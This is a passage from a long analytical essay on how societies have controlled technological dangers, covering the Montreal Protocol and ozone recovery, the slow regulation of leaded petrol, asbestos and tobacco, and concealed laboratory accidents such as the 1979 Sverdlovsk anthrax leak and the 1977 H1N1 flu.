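For more than a decade after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, few of the people involved found the problem easy. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative", and manufacturers ran an aggressive publicity campaign against it. In 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned aerosols in the 1970s if they had known what they now knew. Three years later European leaders were still accusing the Americans of "scare-mongering". The British government opposed controls partly because CFC exports were valuable and because it listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

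Scientists had not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when countries signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. Aircraft were flying through the hole that month to measure its chemistry, and the researchers announced their strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible about two weeks after the signing. An expert panel organised by NASA confirmed the link in 1988.

Substitutes for CFCs weren't ready either. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could probably have them within about five years if regulation guaranteed a market. Countries agreed to halve CFC use before anyone could buy a good replacement for the gas in a car's air conditioner. The treaty then gave companies a reason to finish the work, so the problem looks easy now partly because countries decided to tackle it.

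A fair judgement has to separate what people could see at the time from what they learned or created later:

| Feature that helped | When people could see it | Was it there from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies made CFCs | 1974 | Yes |
| Most spray cans were easy to give up | 1970s | Yes |
| Voters feared skin cancer | 1970s | Yes |
| Scientists could measure CFCs in the air | 1970s | Yes |
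| The US would gain even by acting alone | By 1987 | Mostly |
| Substitutes were possible at a reasonable cost | From 1986, with many on sale only after the treaty | Partly, but regulation sped them up |
| Countries outside the treaty lost trade, and poorer members got help | 1987–1990 | No, negotiators created this |

Four of the seven features were visible in the 1970s and did not result from the treaty. That is enough to call ozone depletion an easier problem than most, even by the standards of the time. But the objection about hindsight rules out the stronger claim that the problem would have solved itself or that any competent group of governments would have solved it, because the trade ban and the fund were good ideas that somebody had to think of and defend.

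### The world without the treaty

In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost about two-thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065. The EPA projected a smaller but still disastrous loss of 50% by 2100.

Both figures probably overstate what the treaty achieved, because they compare it with a world where nobody does anything. People would have noticed the damage long before 2065. Many countries cut CFCs earlier and more deeply than the treaty required, and some economists infer that they would have made large cuts anyway. Sunstein takes this argument seriously but points out that those countries may have cut early because they knew binding limits were coming. Without the treaty, the outcome would therefore have been somewhere between those simulations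 and the world we have. It probably would not have been very close to the world we have, since European governments went into the negotiations wanting only a freeze and poorer countries were planning to use more CFCs.

Measurements support a smaller claim with less guesswork. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole averaged 25 million km² during the peak season. It would have been about 3.5 million km² larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level, Newman said when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) released this year's figures.

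The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to a September 2026 bulletin from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Weather over Antarctica explains most of the difference. The long-term trend is a slow recovery, but someone could cite 2025 alone to say that the problem was nearly over, or 2026 alone to say that the treaty was failing. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of 2026.

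Those dates depend on members closing some gaps. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from this exempted use are slowing the recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade.

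The Montreal Protocol is a clear success by the loose standard of eventual control, and it came much closer to timely control than cars did. The ozone hole appeared before the treaty and will keep returning for decades, so people did not prevent all the damage. But they acted while the worst of it was over a nearly empty continent and would heal if they stopped adding chlorine. With a danger that became permanent at the same stage, the thirteen years between warning and treaty would have led to far more harm.

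### Cheating and its discovery

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The increase was roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Other researchers traced around half of it to eastern China, where investigators had found foam makers using the gas illegally. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

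Optimists can fairly point out that somebody noticed the cheating and that it then stopped. Detection was much easier because CFC-11 has no natural source and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so instruments on a mountain in Hawaii can detect a factory's emissions from thousands of kilometres away. Even so, exposing the problem took about six years, and finding the source depended on which regions happened to have monitoring stations. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed more stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but did not agree on either.

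The treaty's members have done better with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a problem the treaty helped to create. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to phase HFCs down in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

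### When one favourable case stands for a whole class

Suppose that four features help people to control a danger: few producers, affordable substitutes, a powerful country that gains by acting alone, and a way to make staying out expensive. Suppose also that the odds of success are 1 to 9 with none of these features, and that each one triples the odds. The table applies this to 100 imaginary dangers, most of which have few of the features:

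| Favourable features | Chance of success | Dangers | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 25% | 28 | 7 |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 75% | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| All | 38% | 100 | 38 |

Ozone depletion belongs in the bottom group of ten. Anyone who treats it as typical will expect people to control about 90% of dangers, but the true rate is 38%. A danger with only one of the features has a 25% chance of being controlled, so the error is larger there.

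Even someone who drew successes at random, instead of hand-picking ozone, would get a sample of unusually easy problems, because dangers with three or four features make up 47% of the successes (18 of 38) but only 22% of the whole class. Remembering some failures as well would correct the success rate only if the person also noticed how the failures differed from the successes.

Nobody knows how much each factor contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success, and the ozone case alone can't settle it. A single success doesn't reveal whether the substitutes mattered more than the trade ban, or whether DuPont would have changed its position without the earlier ban on sprays. Adding Kyoto helps less than it seems to, because the two treaties differ in almost every way that might matter. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, thought the comparison played down how different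 the two problems were. Separating the causes would require comparing many treaties, including those that achieved little. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett counts Montreal among a few treaties that succeed and says that most barely change what governments do.

Ozone still belongs in the comparison because it meets all five rules for including a case. It should count as one success among dangers that varied widely in difficulty, and should get more weight only when forecasting a danger with the same advantages.

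## Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco: dangers controlled only after great harm

Thomas Midgley, the American chemist who invented CFCs, had earlier helped to put lead in petrol. Governments agreed to limit CFCs thirteen years after scientists first warned about them. They took about fifty years to make serious cuts to lead, and they still haven't stopped people from mining asbestos or selling cigarettes. Pessimists often cite all three cases. Four dates show how slowly people responded:

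| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1898 | 1939 |
| Strong evidence | 1965–1979 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955–1964 for cancer | 1950 |
| First effective restriction | 1970s | 1983 | 1970s |
| Control in most of the world | By 2012 | Not yet | Not yet |

Some of these dates are debatable, especially those of the first effective restrictions, but no reasonable choice of dates would make the response quick.

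### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Midgley found that tetraethyl lead prevented it. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would linger over busy streets. Midgley answered that the company had given the question serious thought but had no experimental data, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil then set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

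In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's laboratories in New Jersey began to hallucinate and soon died. Four of his colleagues died within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six workers had died at two other sites. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 1925.

The conference lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, replied that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisoning. Ethyl's Frank Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

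Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

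The toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who had spoken for the industry at the conference, ran the laboratory that did much of this work. He distinguished sharply between conjecture and proven harm, a standard that Nriagu (1998) calls *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. Under this standard, the industry would regulate itself until somebody produced data showing harm. But the companies selling the product were also paying for the only studies that could have counted against it, which made the standard less scientific than it sounded.

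Kehoe's data had a serious flaw because everyone in his comparison groups had also absorbed lead from human activity. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and decided that lead was natural and harmless at those levels. When critics objected, he tested farmers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. If a supposedly unexposed group has two-thirds as much lead as the exposed group, comparing them will reveal only about a third of the harm, assuming harm is proportional to lead.

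Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, discovered the mistake because lead kept contaminating his rock samples. He learned to keep it out, then measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried far more lead than their ancestors. Caltech, his university, gives his estimate at the time as up to 100 times more, while Needleman and Gee put the figure from his research at about 600 times. According to the more recent *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, people before industry had about 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, while a survey in 1976–1980 found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5, which is over 300 times as much.

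Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding Patterson's work soon after he turned down research money from Ethyl.

The US began to phase out leaded petrol partly to protect catalytic converters rather than children's health. New cars needed the converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins them. The EPA issued a separate health rule in December 1973 that was meant to cut lead emissions by 60–65% by 1980. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), written by the two officials who drafted the rule, reports that the industry predicted as many as 50 refineries would close. Only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule. Ethyl and DuPont persuaded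 a court to overturn the rule, but an appeal court restored it in 1976. The judges said that regulation under the Clean Air Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", which was close to what Henderson's side had asked for in 1925.

Other countries followed over the next four decades. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. When this was announced, Rob De Jong of the UN Environment Programme said that leaded petrol had been a mistake from the start, "even if people may not have known it at the time", but some people did know then and had told the Surgeon General.

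### What the lead did

In 1979 Herbert Needleman measured the lead in children's milk teeth and found that children with high levels scored about five points lower on IQ tests. The lead industry dismissed the difference as small. But if IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point drop for everyone raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%.

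The sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the combined IQ of living Americans by about 824 million points. They also found that over half the population had too much lead in childhood by the standard of the time. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites both findings. The IQ loss averages roughly 2.6 points per person. Nobody has blood tests for most Americans born before the 1970s, so the researchers combined national blood surveys with records of leaded petrol use to estimate how much lead those people had absorbed as children. They then applied the IQ loss per unit of lead from earlier studies. If that figure were wrong, the total would change a good deal, though it would still be very large.

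Deaths are harder to count because lead kills mainly through heart disease and strokes, which have many other causes. In *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimated that lead killed 0.53 million people in 1990 and 0.90 million in 2019. They used the Global Burden of Disease study, which models how much lead people in each country have absorbed and estimates how many fewer would have died if they had absorbed very little. In 2023 the economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated a much higher 5.5 million or so deaths for 2019, mostly because they counted heart damage that doesn't come from raised blood pressure. Both studies include lead from paint, batteries and other sources as well as petrol.

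### Asbestos

In 1898 the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported on asbestos dust. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with a fatal lung disease. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that only he was still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories were now more careful about dust. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. By 1918 insurers in the US and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

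In 1930 Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, published the first proper health study of asbestos workers. About a quarter of the 363 workers they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66% of those employed for 20 years or more.

Even 66% was probably too low, because Merewether and Price examined only current workers. Suppose a factory hires 100 people, 50 of them become ill, and 30 of those leave or die. An inspector who visits later will find 20 sick workers out of 70, or 29%, even though 50% of those hired became ill. Deane described this survivorship bias in 1898, when she warned that every unhealthy trade has some "old workers" who appear to thrive. When Gee visited British asbestos factories as a union adviser in the 1980s, workers made the same mistake by pointing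 to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party.

The 1930 study led to the world's first asbestos dust rules the following year. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect people who used asbestos, such as the workers who insulated pipes. The authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and he published the result although the company's directors tried to suppress it. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, sometimes after only a few months of exposure.

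In 1983, Iceland became the first country to ban all uses of asbestos, according to IISD's *Asbestos*. Britain and the European Union adopted full bans in the late 1990s. More than 70 countries have now banned asbestos, according to *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026). Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine it in large quantities.

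Girardi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 230,700 deaths worldwide in 2023 from exposure at work. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization, similarly gives more than 200,000 deaths a year, based on estimates for 2016. The newer figure starts from mesothelioma, since asbestos causes nearly all of it. Let M be a country's death rate from mesothelioma, N the rate among unexposed people, and M* the rate among heavily exposed workers. The researchers estimate the exposed share of the population as

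(M − N) / (M* − N)

They then use that share to work out how many lung, throat and ovarian cancers asbestos caused. The method works less well where doctors often miss mesothelioma. It also reflects exposure from decades earlier, because mesothelioma appears about 40 years after exposure. Girardi and colleagues report that exposure to asbestos fell by only 0.4% between 1990 and 2023, but a figure based on mesothelioma deaths mostly compares exposure around 1950 with exposure around 1983, so it can hardly show whether recent bans have worked.

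### The American asbestos rule in 2026

The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. In 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule against the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, including brakes, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine. The rule gives some companies years to comply. The Trump administration planned to reconsider it but dropped the plan in July 2025, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

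On 19 November 2026 the same appeal court dismissed every challenge to the new rule, including those from the chemical industry, which wanted a weaker rule, and from unions and health groups, which wanted a stronger one. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members, so the court had no power to decide the case. The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first American asbestos ban under the chemicals law to survive such a challenge.

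The court left the ban in place without deciding whether it was lawful, so the ban's legal position is still insecure. Another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule after considering the arguments in full. The 2024 rule also does nothing about the asbestos already in old buildings. One of the firefighters' unions cited evidence that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered its claim of future harm too speculative. The court also rejected the industry's challenge on procedural grounds, so it wasn't favouring one side.

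### Tobacco

Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, published a study in 1939 showing that lung cancer patients were much more likely than healthy people to be heavy smokers. It attracted little notice outside Germany. The evidence became hard to ignore in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the US, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published larger studies.

These were case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Doll and Hill interviewed 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals and 649 male patients with other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer (647 to 2) as among the others (622 to 27).

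Doll and Hill chose patients by outcome, but their comparison was sound because they included both outcomes. Twice as many cancer patients would have included about twice as many smokers and twice as many non-smokers, so the odds of smoking among them would have stayed about the same. But a case-control study can't show what share of smokers get cancer. Someone with a list of managed and unmanaged technological dangers could use the same method to find which features go with success, even if the list had too many successes to show the success rate. The method would fail only if those features also affected which cases got onto the list.

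The tobacco companies responded by spreading doubt, which an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, called "our product" in 1969. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. Much of the money went to projects that had little to do with whether smoking was dangerous, which let the companies say for decades that scientists were still looking into it.

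Governments were slow to control tobacco. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress required a mild warning on packets soon afterwards. Norway banned all tobacco advertising in 1975. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, commits its members to restrict advertising, print large health warnings and protect people from second-hand smoke. More than 180 countries have joined, though the US has not.

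About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10% do now. The WHO estimates that the share of adults worldwide who use tobacco fell from 26% in 2010 to just under 20% in 2024, but 1.2 billion people still use it. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million who breathe in other people's smoke. Researchers estimate these deaths mainly by comparing the death rates of smokers with those of similar people who don't smoke.

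### Why people acted so late

Lead, asbestos and tobacco all do most of their damage years after people are exposed. Lung cancer usually takes at least 20 years to appear in asbestos workers. By then the factory has often installed better fans, so managers can say that earlier conditions caused the deaths and that the current dust is safe. Nobody can prove them wrong for another 20 years, and then managers can make the same argument again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

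Suppose a product gives 10,000 people a year a fatal dose, but the first of them die 30 years after it goes on sale. Scientists need another 10 years to prove the cause, and governments take 20 more to ban the product. By then 600,000 people have received a fatal dose. If governments had banned the product as soon as scientists proved the cause, the number would still be 400,000. When the delay between exposure and death is long enough, a government that waits for proof will act too late, even if it is honest and quick.

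The second problem is that the profits go to a few companies while the harm is spread over many people. Suppose that each year a product earns ten companies £20 million each and costs a million people £500 each. The harm is £500 million and the profit only £200 million, but each company has £20 million to protect and each victim has only £500 at stake, so the companies are more likely to hire lawyers.

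Those companies also controlled much of the research. Bridbord and Hanson say the lead industry could stop scientists it funded from publishing without its permission. Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) calls Kehoe the industry's designated spokesman. Needleman was hardly neutral, since the industry attacked him over his own work on children, but the facts about funding don't depend on his opinion of Kehoe. The tobacco companies were cleverer in one way, because they could fund real research on cancer and still benefit, as long as it didn't settle whether cigarettes caused it.

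Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco did so much damage because the people at risk had to prove harm. Requiring companies to prove safety first would have drawbacks too. Asbestos prevented some deadly fires, and a strict rule could have kept useful, harmless products off the market for years. Howard had a point when he told the 1925 conference that progress involves risk. But his company could have tried alcohol, which also prevents knock. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed.

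### Eventual control and timely control

Leaded petrol meets the loose standard of eventual control, because governments everywhere deliberately ended its use in cars. They were partly lucky, because catalytic converters would in time have forced lead out of American petrol even without a health rule. But the converters were a response to a clean-air law, and Bridbord and Hanson argue that the health rule sped up the change and encouraged the removal of lead in countries that didn't require converters.

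Asbestos and tobacco are examples of eventual control, though less clearly than leaded petrol. World use of asbestos has fallen by more than half since its peak of 4.7 million tonnes in 1980, and the share of adults who use tobacco has also fallen. Deliberate action explains much of both declines, so both count as controlled, but neither would count if control meant ending the danger.

All three fail the strict standard of timely control because each had done enormous harm before governments acted. A faster response could still have saved many people. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace that estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected between 1969 and 2030. Since roughly 18,600 people would still have fallen ill, even a ban in 1965, soon after scientists had linked asbestos to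 mesothelioma, would have been too late to count as timely.

Anyone who counts past successes needs to choose between the two standards before starting, because the choice determines whether these three cases count as three successes or none.

### How much the optimist's reply is worth

An optimist can correctly reply that chronic poisons never threatened civilisation and that correction did come. Countries grew richer and healthier throughout the period when they were poisoning their citizens. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and around 2000. UNEP estimated that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

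Optimists can also argue that people had little reason to hurry because the harm was slow, and that they would react faster to sudden harm. The events of 1924 partly support this. When workers hallucinated and died within days, the story made front pages, New York banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl soon stopped selling it. But sales resumed after the committee found no similar poisoning among drivers and garage workers, which people took as a sign that the fuel was safe.

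These cases are poor evidence about how people would respond to an obvious emergency, but much better evidence about dangers that build up slowly while somebody makes money from them. A danger of that kind could also be catastrophic. People corrected their mistakes with lead because they had fifty years to do it, and because the geologist Clair Patterson happened to need very clean samples. If the damage had become irreversible for everyone after twenty years, his paper would have come too late.

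Controlling a danger also doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Adults who absorbed lead as children don't regain the IQ points they lost, and people who breathed asbestos before their country banned it will keep developing mesothelioma for decades.

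## Laboratory accidents that were concealed or never counted

Accidents with dangerous germs are easier to hide than the harms of lead, asbestos and tobacco, which became famous failures even though companies hid some of the evidence. Often only a laboratory's own staff know that an accident has happened, and they risk blame or lost funding if they report it. Hidden accidents, like forgotten failures, are missing from the record and make the success rate look higher than it is.

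Concealment can also create a false success. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain had all joined a treaty banning biological weapons by the time it took effect in 1975. Ten years later, the Soviet Union was employing tens of thousands of scientists to make these weapons. Because the program was hidden, someone listing well-managed dangers at the time could reasonably have included biological weapons.

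### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects grazing animals, killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet journals reported the next year that the victims had caught it by eating or handling meat from sick animals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

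The Soviet account was hard to dismiss because sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax that spring, and the disease had been in the region since before 1917. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the US and described 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating infected meat, and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long been asking to investigate, thought they had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence.

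In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had run the region for the Communist Party at the time of the outbreak. He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

Meselson's team reached the city the following month. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They had the names of 68 victims who had died and whose families the government was compensating. They also read gravestones, used notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviewed survivors and the families and friends of the dead.

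They then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived in it. Five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes in the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so these five were probably exposed no earlier than that day.

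Airport weather records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday, and not again before the first person fell ill two days later. All six villages where livestock had died lay further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The animals that officials blamed for the outbreak had therefore caught anthrax from the same cloud as the people.

Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths. They started from the official list of 68, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, mention higher totals of about 105 from witnesses and as many as a thousand from an article. A figure in the sixties has the best support because 61 gravestones match names on the official list, although that list came from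 KGB files.

The Sverdlovsk laboratory was near the southern edge of the city, and the wind came from the north. A wind from the south would have carried the spores over many more people, so the accident was a near miss as well as a disaster, like some Cold War nuclear accidents.

For 13 years, a careful researcher could have attributed the outbreak to bad meat. The truth came out because pathologists kept their notes and the Soviet government fell. A similar accident in a country whose government survived might still be recorded as a natural outbreak.

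Democracies have concealed laboratory infections too. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) cites a review of medical records that found 423 infections in the American biological weapons programme between 1943 and 1969. Three people died, in 1951, 1959 and 1964, and the army disclosed their deaths only under pressure from Congress, towards the end of the Vietnam War.

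### The influenza of 1977

An influenza epidemic began in northeast China in May 1977 and spread around the world. People called it Russian flu because the Soviet Union reported it first. It was mild, and nearly everyone who caught it was 26 or younger. Many older people had some immunity because they had already been exposed to this type of influenza, H1N1, which had circulated until 1957 and then disappeared.

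Influenza viruses accumulate copying errors as they pass from person to person, so a virus that has spread for 27 years should look clearly different from its ancestor. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared the 1977 virus with samples from 1947 to 1957. The closest matches dated from 1948 to 1951, and one protein differed at only four of its 566 positions.

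The simplest explanation is that the virus had spent most of those years in a freezer, where it could not copy itself. Some researchers suggested that it had been preserved in natural ice or had persisted in an animal in which it hardly changed, but Rozo and Gronvall think a natural origin is unlikely given how influenza normally evolves. Pielke recounts in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the American virologist Edwin Kilbourne found the idea of a deep freeze disturbing because it implied secret experiments with live virus.

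Rozo and Gronvall weigh three ways in which people could have released it:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The Soviet Union had a weapons programme, and people of military age lacked immunity | Experts doubt that the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon | Unlikely, but not ruled out |
| Laboratory accident | Many samples had a trait typical of laboratory work | Nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of northeast China almost at once | Possible, but a single accident fits poorly |
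| Vaccine trial, or a test that infected volunteers or recruits on purpose | Soviet and Chinese researchers were testing live vaccines on many people | No published record of a trial that went wrong | Most likely |

At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76% of them, fell ill within nine days, which seems to favour a deliberate release. But Rozo and Gronvall point out that military doctors probably investigated and documented outbreaks better than civilian colleges did, so soldiers may stand out in the record only because doctors were counting them.

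WHO dismissed a laboratory accident as the source of the 1977 H1N1 outbreak at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Their denials are weak evidence, because those laboratories had the most to lose by saying otherwise.

The case for a vaccine trial is stronger, though still circumstantial. In 1976 an outbreak of another H1N1 virus among soldiers in New Jersey raised fears of a pandemic, which gave researchers a reason to thaw old samples. Nearly 40,000 Soviet children had taken part in trials of live influenza vaccines between 1962 and 1973. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu later told a colleague, Peter Palese, that the 1977 virus came from vaccine trials that had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Chu was well placed to know, but his account reached print second-hand.

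Rozo and Gronvall conclude that probably no laboratory accident has ever caused a global epidemic. Furmanski, in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, objected to treating vaccine development as separate from other risky research. Rozo and Gronvall answered in *Reply to “The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards”* that he had mischaracterised their findings. The distinction between vaccine development and other risky research matters to someone deciding which experiments to allow, but much less to someone asking how well people control dangerous germs, because an escape and a botched vaccine trial would both count as failures.

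The number of deaths is very uncertain. Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate of under 5 per 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. In a world of about 4.2 billion people, that rate would mean fewer than 210,000 deaths. But death rates differ between countries, and popular accounts often put the worldwide total at 700,000. Another influenza virus was circulating at the same time, making it harder to tell which virus caused which deaths. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the death toll at Sverdlovsk.

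Some scientists with nothing to hide kept quiet about the origin of the 1977 flu pandemic. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted Soviet and Chinese colleagues to keep cooperating with them.

### Counting the accidents

Manheim and Lewis tried to list every publicly known event from 1975 to 2016 in which human decisions or mistakes exposed people or animals to an especially dangerous germ. They included germs that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that health workers caught from patients. They drew on earlier reviews, news reports, books and government documents, but did not search systematically. They found 71 events, including a few deliberate attacks and many exposures that made nobody ill.

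They call their list a lower bound, with good reason. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 events. The list itself is also uneven, with 28 events in the four years from 2003 to 2006, or seven a year, compared with about one a year in the rest of the period. A group called the Sunshine Project had used freedom-of-information requests to get American universities' records for exactly those years, which probably explains at least part of the peak. Accidents may also have become more common, since American research on such germs expanded quickly after the 2001 anthrax letters.

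Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched more systematically. They looked for set phrases in a database of medical papers, checked three specialist databases, and read reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. About 77% of the infections were in the US and fewer than 2% in Africa. Some of that gap reflects how much research each place does, but they warn that voluntary reports may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

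Canadian reports show how much such a search can miss. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections from a 22-year period. Since the end of 2015, Canadian law has required licensed laboratories to report accidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 people with suspected or confirmed infections in seven years, at least eight of them confirmed.

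An anonymous survey of laboratory workers in Belgium found an even larger gap. Manheim and Lewis report that it found 74 to 95 laboratory infections beyond the three that had been publicly reported, so public reports covered only 3–4% of the total. The survey included hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories, so that share may not apply to the most dangerous work.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate what two incomplete lists have both missed. Suppose one list has A events, another has B, and m events appear on both. The first list caught m of the second list's B events, so it probably caught about the same share of all events. The total is then roughly

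A × B / m

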